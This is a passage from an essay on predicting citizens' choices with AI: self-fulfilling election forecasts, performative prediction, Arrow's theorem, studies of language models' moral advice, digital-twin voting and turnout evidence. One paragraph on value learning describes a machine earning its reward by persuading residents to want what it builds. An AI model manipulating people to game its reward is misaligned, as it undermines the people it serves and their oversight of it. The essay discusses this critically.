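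According to Scriven's summary, the British scientist Donald MacKay held that people cannot believe a prediction of what they will choose, whoever makes it. The reason is roughly that a prediction based on a voter's state of mind describes that state before she heard the prediction, and believing the prediction changes it. Somebody else could believe the same prediction without changing the voter's state of mind.

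Philosophers call this group of problems the paradox of predictability, because it seems to conflict with determinism, the view that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) resolve the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. If determinism is true, an observer outside the universe could in principle predict all of it, but a predictor inside the universe cannot always do so, because it is part of what it is trying to predict. In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos (2024) argues that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove their own prediction. Free will does not seem essential to the paradox, since, as Scriven noted, anyone could program a computer to defy forecasts.

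Whichever reading is correct, a government is part of the world it predicts. It wants forecasts so that it can act on them, but its actions can reveal what it forecast. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver can infer that the agent expects another accident, and may take more care and prove the agent wrong. If a government cancelled a referendum because its model forecast a defeat, voters could likewise guess the forecast. The government could hide its reasons, as the officials do in Asimov's "Franchise", to stop citizens from upsetting the forecast, but then citizens could not contest it either.

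### When several forecasts would come true

A continuous response guarantees at least one self-confirming forecast, but there may be several. Suppose voters like to back a winner. A candidate gets 40% of the vote if the forecast is 45% or lower and 60% if it is 55% or higher. In between, each extra point in the forecast adds two points to the result. Forecasts of 40%, 50% and 60% would all come true. A forecaster who knew this could make the candidate lose by publishing 40% or win by publishing 60%, and either forecast would match an honest count.

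Any of these figures would prove accurate if published, so the forecaster has to choose among them on other grounds, such as a preference for one of the candidates. A choice made that way would be hard to detect, because an auditor who compared the forecast with the result would find no error and every vote would be genuine. Voters still have some effect, because their reactions determine which forecasts can come true, but the forecaster chooses among the possible winners.

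Palacio-Vera's model suggests when this power is greatest. He calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, since each withdraws money because they expect the others to. Drivers who avoid a road that they expect to be busy are hermits. If everybody is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when no correct private forecast is, because the announcement settles what people will do. With a significant share of hermits, whether a correct public forecast is possible depends on whether a correct private one is, so the forecaster has less power over what people do and must find out more about it.

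### Accurate forecasts and good ones

Machine-learning researchers study such effects as performative prediction, which Perdomo and three colleagues set out in *Performative Prediction* (2020). The usual theory of machine learning assumes that a model's predictions do not affect the data it is later used on, and performative prediction drops that assumption. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a process in which engineers fit a model to data, people change their behaviour once the model is in use, and the engineers then face different data.

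The theory distinguishes stable models from optimal ones. Let *E*(*a*, *b*) be the average error of model *b* when people have reacted to model *a*. Model *a* is stable if no alternative *b* makes *E*(*a*, *b*) smaller than *E*(*a*, *a*), so retraining on the new data would bring no improvement. It is optimal if no alternative *b* makes *E*(*b*, *b*) smaller than *E*(*a*, *a*), where each model's error is measured after people have reacted to that model. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) recommends stability because it ends constant retraining. But a test of stability uses only data that the current model has brought about, whereas optimality, as *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains, depends on what would have happened under a different model.

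The difference can be very large. In Perdomo's example, the forecaster who announces roughly 50% is right on average, because the event then happens about half the time, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell when it will happen. Announcing 0% would cut the chance of the event to 1%, and announcing 100% would raise it to 99%. Both of these forecasts are slightly off but are far better guides to what will happen. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) likewise found that methods that search for a stable model can end up with the least accurate one. In politics, this gives forecasters who care only about accuracy a reason to make citizens easier to predict, for example by turning a close race into a landslide.

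Accuracy also doesn't make a forecast good for the people it affects. Suppose a bank's model predicts that people in a poor district will default on their loans, so the bank charges them more interest, which causes more of them to default. The forecast is correct and may even be stable, but the borrowers are worse off. By contrast, if a forecast of an epidemic prompts a government to act in time, the forecast will look wrong afterwards, although it may have saved thousands of lives.

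*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes predicting accurately from steering people towards a particular outcome. Perdomo notes that designers can build steering into a model by scoring it on the outcomes it brings about instead of on its errors. Somebody must then decide which outcomes are better, but in an election the voters are supposed to decide that.

### Deliberations that never take place

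A government might also want to know what citizens would think after studying the evidence and debating it with one another. Citizens' assemblies are meant to show this by bringing randomly selected people together, often for several days. They are slow and expensive, so a government might be tempted to forecast an assembly's conclusion instead of holding one. Without an assembly, there would be no members whose reactions to the forecast could make it wrong, but there would also be no result to check it against.

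The government could still test its method indirectly. Suppose it plans 200 local assemblies on new roads, seals a forecast for each, and then holds a random 50 of them. If 45 of the 50 forecasts prove right, about 90% of the other 150 probably are too, although with so few cases the true figure could be nearer 80%. At 90%, about 15 of the remaining forecasts would be wrong, and nobody would know which. The result would also apply only to similar questions and people. Digital twins do much worse on unfamiliar topics, where deliberation may well change the most minds. As issues and opinions changed, the government would have to keep holding some real assemblies to check whether its forecasts were still accurate.

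There may be no single answer to forecast. A woman's view of a proposed bypass could depend on who else is in the discussion, which expert speaks first, and whether anyone remembers that the fields used to flood. If a model simulated the discussion 1,000 times, she might end up in favour in 620 of the runs. Somebody would have to decide which experts and neighbours to include in the simulation, and whether 620 is enough to count as a vote for the bypass. Those decisions could change the result, much as a forecaster can change it by choosing between 40% and 60%.

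To get the answer right, a simulation would presumably have to generate the arguments that change people's minds, including some nobody has thought of yet. If the government publishes these arguments, the woman can examine them and reply, which would begin a real deliberation. If it publishes only the conclusion, she learns that she would support the bypass after reflection, but not why. She might reasonably defer to the forecast, as people defer to a well-informed friend, and she might vote more wisely for it. But she would not have formed the judgment her vote expresses, so her vote would fail the test of authorship even if the forecast was correct.

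## What it would mean for machines to make value judgments

Suppose a town can afford a swimming pool, a clinic or a library, but only one of them. Even if a model correctly forecast every resident's vote, the council would still have to decide what to build. A machine could help with three tasks, all of which people call making value judgments. It could infer what each resident values, weigh those values against one another where they conflict, or judge for itself what the town ought to build. A machine might be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others, so testing it on one provides little evidence of how well it would do the rest.

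### Inferring what a person values

To infer a person's values, a machine needs evidence such as what she buys, how she has voted and what she tells an interviewer. It then estimates what matters to her and how much. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that machines should learn values statistically, because people cannot adequately describe their values in any set of rules. Somebody who says that promises must be kept will make exceptions for emergencies. She could never list all the exceptions in advance, but a model could learn from examples roughly which ones she would accept.

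Behaviour is the most plentiful evidence of a person's values, but it also depends on her habits and options. A woman who drives to work every day may love her car, or there may be no bus. A smoker who buys a packet a day may support a higher tobacco tax because he hopes it will make him stop. His purchases show a strong preference for cigarettes, but the value he endorses, meaning the one he would stand by after thinking about it, is giving them up. A model given only his purchases would probably cast his vote against the tax.

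A model that had also interviewed him might predict his vote correctly. It would have evidence of both his craving and his wish to be rid of it, and somebody would have to decide which the government should serve. The values people endorse seem the better guide for the tobacco tax. But people also endorse some values, such as extreme thrift, that would make them miserable if anyone held them to those values. The obvious safeguard is to let people correct the model, which requires them to take part.

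Sometimes a person has no preference for a machine to infer. Hibbard represents values with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that a machine can choose the outcome with the highest number. This works only if the person can compare any two outcomes and her comparisons are consistent, so that if she prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, she also prefers *x* to *z*. Many residents have presumably never compared a clinic with a library. If a model scores the clinic at 6.1 and the library at 5.8 for them, it has supplied a preference they did not have.

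The machine may also change the values it is trying to learn. If its designers reward it for satisfying residents, it can earn that reward by building what residents already want or by persuading them to want something else. Hibbard's remedy is to evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another. For instance, designers could use the values that residents held before the machine did anything. That removes the reward for manipulation, but it also disregards residents who honestly change their minds after using the new library for a year. Designers would need a way to tell legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones, and a record of people's choices would not provide it.

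### Weighing people against one another

The second task is to turn everybody's values into a single decision. Suppose the machine has done the first task perfectly and has a correct record of how nine residents rank the three projects.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A (pool) | B (clinic) | C (library) |
| 3 | C (library) | B (clinic) | A (pool) |
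| 2 | B (clinic) | C (library) | A (pool) |

Three voting rules produce three different winners from the same accurate information. Plurality voting picks the project with the most first choices, which is the pool. A runoff between the two leading projects eliminates the clinic, whose two supporters switch to the library, and the library beats the pool by five votes to four. Pairwise majority compares the projects two at a time, and the clinic wins because it beats the pool by five to four and the library by six to three.

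Each rule has an advantage. Plurality gives the largest group of voters their first choice, a runoff ensures that a majority prefers the winner to the other finalist, and pairwise majority finds the project that no majority would exchange for another. But pairwise majority does not always produce a winner. If a third of the voters rank the projects A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

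The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in a book published in 1951 that every rule of this kind has some such defect. His theorem concerns procedures that turn the rankings of two or more voters into one consistent collective ranking of at least three options. It imposes four conditions:

- The procedure must work for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must do so too.
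- The collective ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two, whatever they think of a third.
- No single voter's preferences may always prevail.

Arrow showed that no procedure can meet all four conditions. Plurality voting breaks the third in the town's case. If the library became unavailable, its three supporters would back the clinic, which would then beat the pool five to four, even though nobody had changed their mind about the clinic or the pool.

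More computing power would not get a machine round Arrow's theorem, but information about how strongly people feel might, because the theorem applies to rankings. Suppose the machine scores each project from 0 to 10 for each resident. For each of the pool's four supporters, the pool scores 10, the clinic 2 and the library 0. For each of the library's three supporters, the library scores 10, the clinic 2 and the pool 0. For each of the clinic's two supporters, the clinic scores 10, the library 6 and the pool 0. The totals are 40 for the pool, 34 for the clinic and 42 for the library, so the library wins.

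This result depends on treating one person's 10 as equal to another's. If the pool's supporters feel everything 10% more intensely than the others, their scores should be 11, 2.2 and 0, and the pool wins with 44. Observing their choices could not show whether they do, because multiplying all of a person's scores by 1.1 would not change any of her choices. Brain scans might one day help, but even a perfect measure of intensity would not show that the town should add up the scores. A council that cared most about the least satisfied resident would build the clinic, because it gives everyone at least 2, while either of the other projects leaves somebody with 0.

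Choosing the rule is therefore also a value judgment. A machine could try to choose the rule by asking the residents. If they care only about what the town builds, the pool's four supporters will rank plurality first, pairwise majority second and the runoff third, because that is the order in which they like the results. The other residents will also rank the rules by their results, so the votes on the rules will have the same pattern as the votes on the projects. A plurality vote will then choose plurality, a runoff will choose the runoff, and pairwise majority will choose pairwise majority. The machine would need a further rule to decide which of these votes to hold, then another to choose that rule, and so on without end.

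The machine can stop this regress by adopting a standard that it does not derive from the residents' preferences, such as putting the worst-off first, but then it is judging what is right, which is the third task. So knowing everyone's preferences is not enough to reach a decision. Human institutions face the same regress and usually stop it with a constitution that people accept out of habit or because they think it fair.

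### Voting rules when the machine is wrong

The choice of rule also affects how much a machine's mistakes matter. In *Generative AI voting* (2024; journal version February 2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections, using six language models and, for comparison, a conventional neural network. Some of the elections were American presidential contests, and the others came from a 2023 participatory budgeting campaign in the Swiss city of Aarau, in which residents voted on how to spend public money.

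The researchers compared options in pairs to measure how often simulated voters agreed with real ones. The two agreed 84.5% of the time in the two-candidate American elections, but only 28% in a survey about hypothetical budget projects and under 6% in Aarau's actual vote, which offered many projects. The simulated voters were also less consistent when voting on the same projects with different kinds of ballot. People's choices matched 97.1% of the time, compared with 74.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

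The collective choices of simulated voters matched the real results much better under some voting rules than others. A common rule for budget votes, called utilitarian greedy, funds the most popular projects in order until the money runs out. Aarau instead used the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their parts. Under equal shares and another proportional rule, the projects that simulated voters chose matched the real winners 69.9% of the time on average, 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule.

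Equal shares is robust partly because cheap projects need few supporters, so they tend to win even when many ballots are wrong. Its advantage fell to 22.8% when the comparison used the same number of winning projects under both rules. In Aarau, 84% of the winners would have stayed the same if 80% of voters had abstained. That protects the result against a bad model, but it also means that most voters' participation made little difference. Equal shares can also choose several cheaper projects over an expensive one that many people want, so a city that adopted it to guard against machine errors would also be making a choice about fairness.

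Majumdar and her co-authors propose AI representatives mainly for people who want to vote but have little engagement, digital skill or trust. In their simulations, representing these people recovered more of the result lost through abstention than representing voters at random. But robustness has another limit: errors that all favour the same side do not cancel out, and a voting rule cannot correct such a bias unless somebody knows about it. In the American elections that Qi and colleagues simulated, the gap between men's and women's votes was about three times as large among Claude's simulated voters as among real ones.

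### Judging what is right

For the third task, a machine uses a description of a situation and what it learned in training to produce a verdict, usually with reasons. The verdict does not have to match anyone's preferences, and there is no agreed list of correct answers to compare it with, so it is hard to test. Most researchers have instead asked people how good they think the machine's answers are.

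People have rated language models' advice and moral explanations highly. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, showed each of 404 people one of 50 questions from ten advice columns, with a columnist's reply and ChatGPT's. Participants found ChatGPT's replies more balanced, complete and empathetic. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong, without telling them who wrote each one. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations above those by humans on almost every measure.

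The humans in that test were undergraduates. A 2025 study by the psychologist Danica Dillion and her colleagues made a more demanding comparison, between GPT-4o and Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral dilemmas in The New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to Scientific American, 900 people rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that the ratings covered 50 dilemmas and differed significantly on every quality except nuance.

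Members of the public might miss flaws that specialists would notice. For a pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) therefore recruited 17 experts, all academics or clergy, among 187 participants who also included business students and members of the public. The researchers used 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have seen his answers. They gave it one of his replies as a guide to style. People who saw both pieces of advice without knowing their source found GPT-4's more useful in 57% of cases. The experts preferred it in 55.5% of cases, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

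A larger experiment with 642 people tested whether they would trust such advice. People who saw only the dilemmas preferred to consult an AI in 27.4% of cases. Another group read both pieces of advice, with the sources labelled, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. A group that read the same advice without labels found the AI's more useful in 53.7%. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the first figure is not strictly comparable with the others, because the first group was asked whom they would rather consult, while the others were asked which advice was more useful.

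### Why good ratings do not show good judgment

The labels changed people's choices by about seven percentage points, although the advice was identical. *A moral Turing test* found a similar effect. People often could not tell human moral justifications from a machine's, and they agreed more with those they believed were human, regardless of who wrote them. Ratings therefore depend partly on factors unrelated to whether the advice is right.

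Style probably also affects how people rate the models' moral judgments. The title of a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes their result to style. Meincke and colleagues tried to control for style by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but they concede that their participants judged the substance and the writing together. Developers also train language models on human approval, so a high approval rating may show mainly that the training worked.

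Even if raters ignored style and source, their ratings would measure only what they believe. In many places in 1800, a panel of 900 citizens would have preferred advice that defended slavery. Newspaper dilemmas also differ from most political decisions, because Appiah's readers want to know what they themselves should do, while a government has to decide which of several groups will pay for something.

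Other researchers examine the models' reasoning instead. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic dilemmas to 13 language models and classified the reasons in more than 600 responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. These stages run from avoiding punishment (stage 1), through respect for rules (stage 4), to universal principles (stage 6). About 86% of the models' responses were at stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for humans. The pattern hardly changed between dilemmas, or when the researchers asked a model to answer as a moral philosopher.

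Kasat and colleagues suspect that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without teaching them to reason that way. High-stage answers alone are weak evidence for this, since a good adviser would also be expected to reason at a higher stage than the average adult. A more worrying result is that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, appealed to high-stage principles while choosing actions that fitted a lower stage. Citizens who judged those models by their stated reasons would misunderstand what they were endorsing. The mismatch was smallest, though still present, in large models trained to reason, so it may shrink further.

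In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) are more optimistic. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral cases for which philosophers had listed the points a good answer should cover. When models discuss a case, their answers miss many of these points. Zhu and Lazar argued that the comparison is unfair, because a good essay doesn't mention everything its author could think of. So they gave the models the philosophers' task of writing the lists. On 100 cases, lists by three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' essays scored 68% to 72%. In another comparison, the models produced more than twice as many points missing from the philosophers' lists as the philosophers produced that were missing from the models'.

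These results show that models can identify the considerations that bear on a case, but not that they weigh them well. The small LLaMA 3.1 8B covered 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than the far more powerful Gemini 2.5 Pro, although LLaMA's essays were much worse. Listing considerations therefore seems to be the easy part. Zhu and Lazar claim only partial support for the idea that the models can reach a reasonable recommendation. They also cite research from 2026 in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A council that relied on such a model might get a different answer about the clinic if its request included an emotional detail unrelated to the decision.

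### Decisions without a clear question

Some critics think that better models would not help. The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity argued in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023) that machines cannot take over politics because of limits on what they can know, whether or not we should let them. Machines do well when the problem is well defined and there is enough data. In his view, the properly political decisions are those that people must make when the situation is ambiguous. After a flood, for example, a town may disagree about whether its problem is weak defences, houses in the wrong place or unfair compensation, and it cannot decide which to solve by measuring the water.

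This is a good objection to systems that optimise a target somebody has already chosen, but it is less convincing against language models, which can propose several ways of seeing a problem and explain what each leaves out. The lists that Zhu and Lazar collected suggest that models may notice more of the relevant considerations than a single expert does. Ambiguity is also hard for humans, and if the evidence does not settle what the town's problem is, the councillors cannot settle it from the evidence either. Statistical methods have often matched or beaten experts at forecasting in uncertain conditions, although those forecasts could be checked against outcomes, unlike the town's choice of problem.

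Innerarity's argument is stronger if it is about who has the right to decide. When a town decides to treat the flood as a matter of fair compensation, it may be committing itself to a certain way of treating its members rather than discovering a fact that already existed. A machine could recommend that commitment, but the residents would not have made it until they accepted it. This is a reason why even a good decision by a machine might still need citizens' consent.

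### Deferring without understanding

Suppose a resident votes for the clinic because a model told her to, and the model was right. If her neighbour asks why, she can only say that the model recommended it. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that people who take moral conclusions on trust lack moral understanding, which involves being able to explain why something is right and apply the same reasons to new cases. If the town later considered a second clinic, the resident would have to ask the model again.

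Her lack of understanding may matter little to the patients, who get their clinic either way. Political decisions mostly affect other people, and it would be self-indulgent to vote for a worse policy simply because one had worked it out alone. A machine can also explain its reasons, and the resident may come to understand them and so no longer be deferring. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some scholars want AI advisers only to prompt people to reflect, not to give them authoritative answers.

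Deference is harder to defend when nobody can check whether the adviser deserves it. A resident can trust a weather forecaster because the forecasts usually come true. She cannot test a model's moral advice that way, and can only compare it with opinions she already holds. The model might condemn slavery and torture every time and still be wrong about how to divide a health budget, just as digital twins that did well on familiar survey questions did badly on new ones. If its answer to an important question then differed from hers, she could not easily tell which was wrong.

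A related objection is that the machine lacks understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current language models are not morally competent if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. But advice can be right even if its source doesn't care about anyone, which is why doctors can learn from a medical ethics textbook. The lack of responsibility is more serious when the machine has the final say, because nobody can hold it accountable for the harm it causes.

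### No neutral judge

Even a competent machine would have to favour some values over others. *The Moral Machine*, a large online experiment, asked people whom a self-driving car should save when it cannot save everyone. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* put such choices to AI systems and compared how much each factor affected the decision, on a scale where 0 means no effect. Whether the people at risk were obeying the law counted for 0.8 with most GPT-4o models and 0.4 with humans. Youth counted for 0.2 with the models and 0.5 with humans. Someone who accepts all these data could say that the models are closer to the truth about age, because every life counts equally, or that the humans are, because children have more to lose.

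The political philosopher John Rawls thought that such disagreements would persist among reasonable people in a free society, because evidence is complicated and people weigh the same considerations differently, depending partly on their experience. If he was right, a machine that settles a dispute imposes one reasonable view on people who hold another. Averaging the views would not avoid this, since it requires an aggregation rule, and reasonable people disagree about those too.

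Disagreement about values does not prove that there is no right answer, and human judges are not neutral either. People accept rulings from courts whose values they do not share if the procedure is fair and they can appeal. Citizens might accept a machine's judgments in the same way if they had authorised it and could overrule or replace it. The machine might also avoid taking sides by setting out what each moral outlook implies, or by drafting statements that opponents can all support, as the Habermas Machine does. In each case, its authority would come at least partly from citizens' acceptance, not from superior judgment alone.

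Whether better judgment would be enough for a machine to decide on people's behalf depends on what ethics is. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) contrasts two views. On the first, which goes back to Plato, acting well means knowing what is good, so a sufficiently well-informed machine could in principle judge better than any person. On the second, acting well means making choices that express what you want and what kind of person you are trying to become, and a machine cannot do that for you. Dai calls a matter political when it involves a contest between human wills, each of which deserves respect. By that definition, a machine could find the best answer to a political question without settling the contest.

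Citizens would have something to decide even if Plato was right that the wisest should rule. Suppose two companies sell models that are both better judges than any human, and one recommends a clinic and the other a library. Residents who want to follow the wiser model must first decide which one that is, and they cannot leave that decision to either model without assuming that it is the wiser one.

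## How people respond to being predictable or replaceable

Even if citizens still have something to decide, they may not take part. Their participation depends partly on what they believe it achieves, and a government could change that belief by forecasting their choices, or by acting on the forecasts instead of counting ballots.

### What one vote is worth

The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gave the standard account of why people vote in a 1968 article, "A Theory of the Calculus of Voting". They wrote a person's reward for voting as

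*R* = *pB* − *C* + *D*.

Here *p* is the chance that her vote changes the result, known as pivotality, and *B* is how much better off she expects to be if her side wins. *C* is what she gives up to vote, such as her time. *D* is what she gains from voting itself, mainly the sense of having done her duty. She should vote if *R* is greater than zero.

Suppose a woman has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, a win for her candidate is worth $100,000 to her, and voting takes $10 worth of her time. Then *pB* is one cent, and she has reason to vote only if *D* is more than $9.99. Now suppose the government elects the president by counting predicted votes instead of ballots, but keeps the polling stations open for anyone who likes going. Her ballot can no longer change the result, so *p* is zero and *D* has to be more than $10, which means that by this calculation, losing all influence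 over the result costs her one cent.

The loss is much larger for a voter who cares about other people. If she values a $5 gain for each of 100 million fellow citizens as much as a $5 gain for herself, *B* is $500 million and *pB* is $50. That covers the cost of voting even if she feels no duty to vote, and she would lose all of it if predicted votes replaced real ones.

Either way, anyone who still voted would do so because of *D*. Riker and Ordeshook included in it the satisfaction of complying with the ethic of voting, affirming one's loyalty to the political system or to a party, and affirming one's efficacy in that system. A loyal party member could presumably still enjoy voting for her party even if the ballots decided nothing. It is harder to see how she could affirm her efficacy that way, unless she didn't know that the ballots had no effect.

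The formula cannot show how much of *D* would remain, because *D* stands for whatever makes people vote when *pB* does not. *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), a later note with the same title as the article, says that adding *D* raised the question of whether Riker and Ordeshook had made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology. They originally aimed to show that people respond logically to how competitive an election is, which researchers can test.

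### When a twin votes for those who stay at home

A forecast of the woman's own vote does not by itself change any term in the formula. If a laboratory knows on Monday how she will vote on Thursday, and the ballots still decide the election, her vote counts for as much as before. A forecast of the result also covers everyone else's votes, so it lowers her estimate of *p* in a one-sided race and raises it in a close one. Her ballot becomes redundant only if the state acts on its forecast of her vote.

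It can also become partly redundant. Majumdar and her co-authors proposed AI representatives for people who would otherwise abstain. Suppose that in an election with two candidates, a digital twin votes for anyone who stays at home, and let *q* be the probability that it votes as she would have done. A correct vote by the twin is worth *pB* to her, and a wrong one costs her about the same. Staying at home is therefore worth *q* × *pB* − (1 − *q*) × *pB*, or (2*q* − 1)*pB*, while voting in person is worth the full *pB*. The advantage of going herself, before she counts the cost and the sense of duty, is

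*pB* − (2*q* − 1)*pB* = 2(1 − *q*)*pB*.

If the twin is no better than a coin toss, *q* is 0.5 and the advantage is the full *pB*. If *q* is 0.85, roughly the accuracy that Qi and colleagues found for American presidential votes, 30% of the advantage remains. The altruistic voter's $50 shrinks to $15, which still covers her $10 cost. If the twin is right 95% of the time, her $50 shrinks to $5, and she will stay at home unless *D* makes up the difference. Her sense of duty may also weaken, since she might feel that the twin has fulfilled it for her.

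### Voting after the result is known

The closest field evidence comes from French citizens who voted when the winner was already known. Before 2005, mainland France and its overseas territories held presidential elections on the same Sunday. Television channels announced the projected result at 8 p.m. Paris time, when it was mid-afternoon in the Caribbean and morning in French Polynesia. These projections always ranked the candidates correctly and usually missed a candidate's share by less than 0.3 percentage points. The territories west of the mainland had about 1.5% of the electorate, so their voters could almost never change who won. In 2002, the defeated candidate Lionel Jospin resigned from office before they had voted.

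A reform that took effect in 2005 moved voting in these western territories to Saturday, before anyone knew the result. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) used the change to estimate how knowing the result affects turnout. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the western territories and from 55% to 64% in the eastern ones, where the reform did not change what voters knew. The western rise was 10 points larger, close to the study's main estimate that knowing the result lowers turnout by about 11 points. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 6 and 18 points.

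Morton and colleagues checked this against parliamentary elections, where each territory elects its own representative, so the mainland result does not settle the local contest. They found no significant effect, which suggests that knowing the result, rather than some other change in the western territories, explains the rise in presidential turnout. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect of several points.

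The news kept some people at home in 2002, but 46% still voted. Some of them may not have heard the result, and in the first round a very lopsided western vote could in theory have changed who reached the run-off. But the winner had 82% of the vote in the run-off, so many people were evidently willing to cast a vote that could not change the result. Duty may not have been their only reason, since Morton and colleagues also found that people who knew the result were more likely to vote for the winner, though this finding rests on only a few elections.

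The effect seems to be smaller when the news is less widely known. Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before French polling stations closed in the 2017 presidential run-off, and *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that this reduced turnout by 3 to 4 percentage points. Presumably many people had already voted or never saw the figures. In the western United States, people may still be voting when broadcasters project a winner from eastern results. Research on whether this lowers turnout has produced mixed findings, partly because some of it relied on unreliable surveys.

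France's late voters are only partly comparable to citizens whose votes are predicted. Other citizens had decided the result by voting, and officials still counted the late ballots. If a model supplied the votes, every citizen would be in the late voters' position, and nobody would have decided the election by going to the polls. People might find that more insulting than voting too late, or they might trust the model and be glad not to have to vote. The French figures show that people are less likely to vote when their votes cannot matter, but they are a poor guide to how far turnout would fall if a model predicted the votes.

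### A rough sense of mattering

Forecasts can discourage voters too, even when the result is still open. In *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020), 1,171 people played five rounds of a voting game. Each player started with $15, belonged to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for that team. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw randomly chosen forecasts of their team's vote share and chance of winning.

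The further the chance of winning was from 50%, the fewer people voted. Compared with even odds, a 70% chance reduced voting by about 3.4 percentage points and a 90% chance by about 6.9. Whether the player's team was ahead or behind made no detectable difference, and neither did the forecast vote share.

Players often voted when one team was well ahead, although the formula recommends against it. Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so a $1 vote paid for itself only if it had more than a 25% chance of being decisive, which happens only when the teams are almost exactly level. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told players that their group had anywhere from about 32 to about 512 members. One vote is much less likely to decide the result in a larger group, but the forecasts had much the same effect at every size. Westwood and his co-authors conclude that people have a rough sense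 of whether their vote might matter, rather than calculating *p*.

This helps explain how turnout in the French territories could change by 11 points when *p* was already tiny. A fall in *p* from one in ten million to zero costs a self-interested voter only a cent, but it means that their vote can no longer matter. A government that introduced predicted votes might be wrong to expect that citizens would not miss an influence that was always negligible.

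The same habit could mislead voters about a very accurate forecast. In another experiment by Westwood and colleagues, with 4,151 people, those who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%. Those who read that she had an 87% chance of winning, for the same race, expected her to get 64.6%. A perfect forecast would give every winner a 100% chance, however narrow the margin. Suppose a perfect forecaster expects 5,001 votes for one candidate and 5,000 for the other. Each of the 5,001 is pivotal, because the race would be tied if any one of them stayed at home. But if they hear only that their candidate is certain to win, they may well decide that their votes aren't needed and stay at home. The forecast would then fail, unless the forecaster had already allowed for their reaction.

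The game is probably better evidence about *p* than about *D*, because the players had only a few dollars at stake and no civic duty to an invented team. In American election surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote. That fits the game's results, but it is only a correlation, and these people may differ from others in ways the surveys did not record.

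### Jill and the brain scanner

All this evidence is about votes that seem unlikely to matter. Being predictable is a separate condition, which philosophers have tested with a story about voting. *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) describes a future in which neuroscientists can predict a person's every decision from her brain activity. A woman named Jill wears a scanner for a month, and the scientists correctly predict her votes for president and governor before she is aware of having decided. They cannot influence her, and when she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, they predict that too.

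In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson report what 122 students in Georgia thought of the story. Of these, 91% agreed that Jill had voted for governor of her own free will, and 90% that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% thought people would lack free will if such technology existed. Eighty percent thought the technology could exist one day, so most did not simply dismiss it as fantasy.

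In another version of the story, the scientists could also alter Jill's brain activity without her noticing. Of the 166 people who read it, 80% said she lacked free will when the scientists changed her vote. When the scientists left her decision alone, 74% thought she had voted freely, compared with 91% in the original story, so the power to interfere made her seem less free even when nobody used it. This matters for politics because a government that can predict its citizens can usually also influence them. Even if it promised never to use its forecasts for that purpose, some citizens might feel less free.

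Many readers may not have accepted that Jill was perfectly predictable. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, gave the same two stories to 102 Americans and found an even sharper contrast: 94% thought that Jill voted freely when the scientists only predicted her choice, and nobody thought so when they manipulated it. But 69% of those who thought she was free also said that she could still have voted for someone else after the brain activity that revealed her choice. The researchers concluded that people had read into the story their own idea of free will, that a choice remains open until the person makes it. If so, the readers were comfortable with a kind of prediction that they did not fully believe in.

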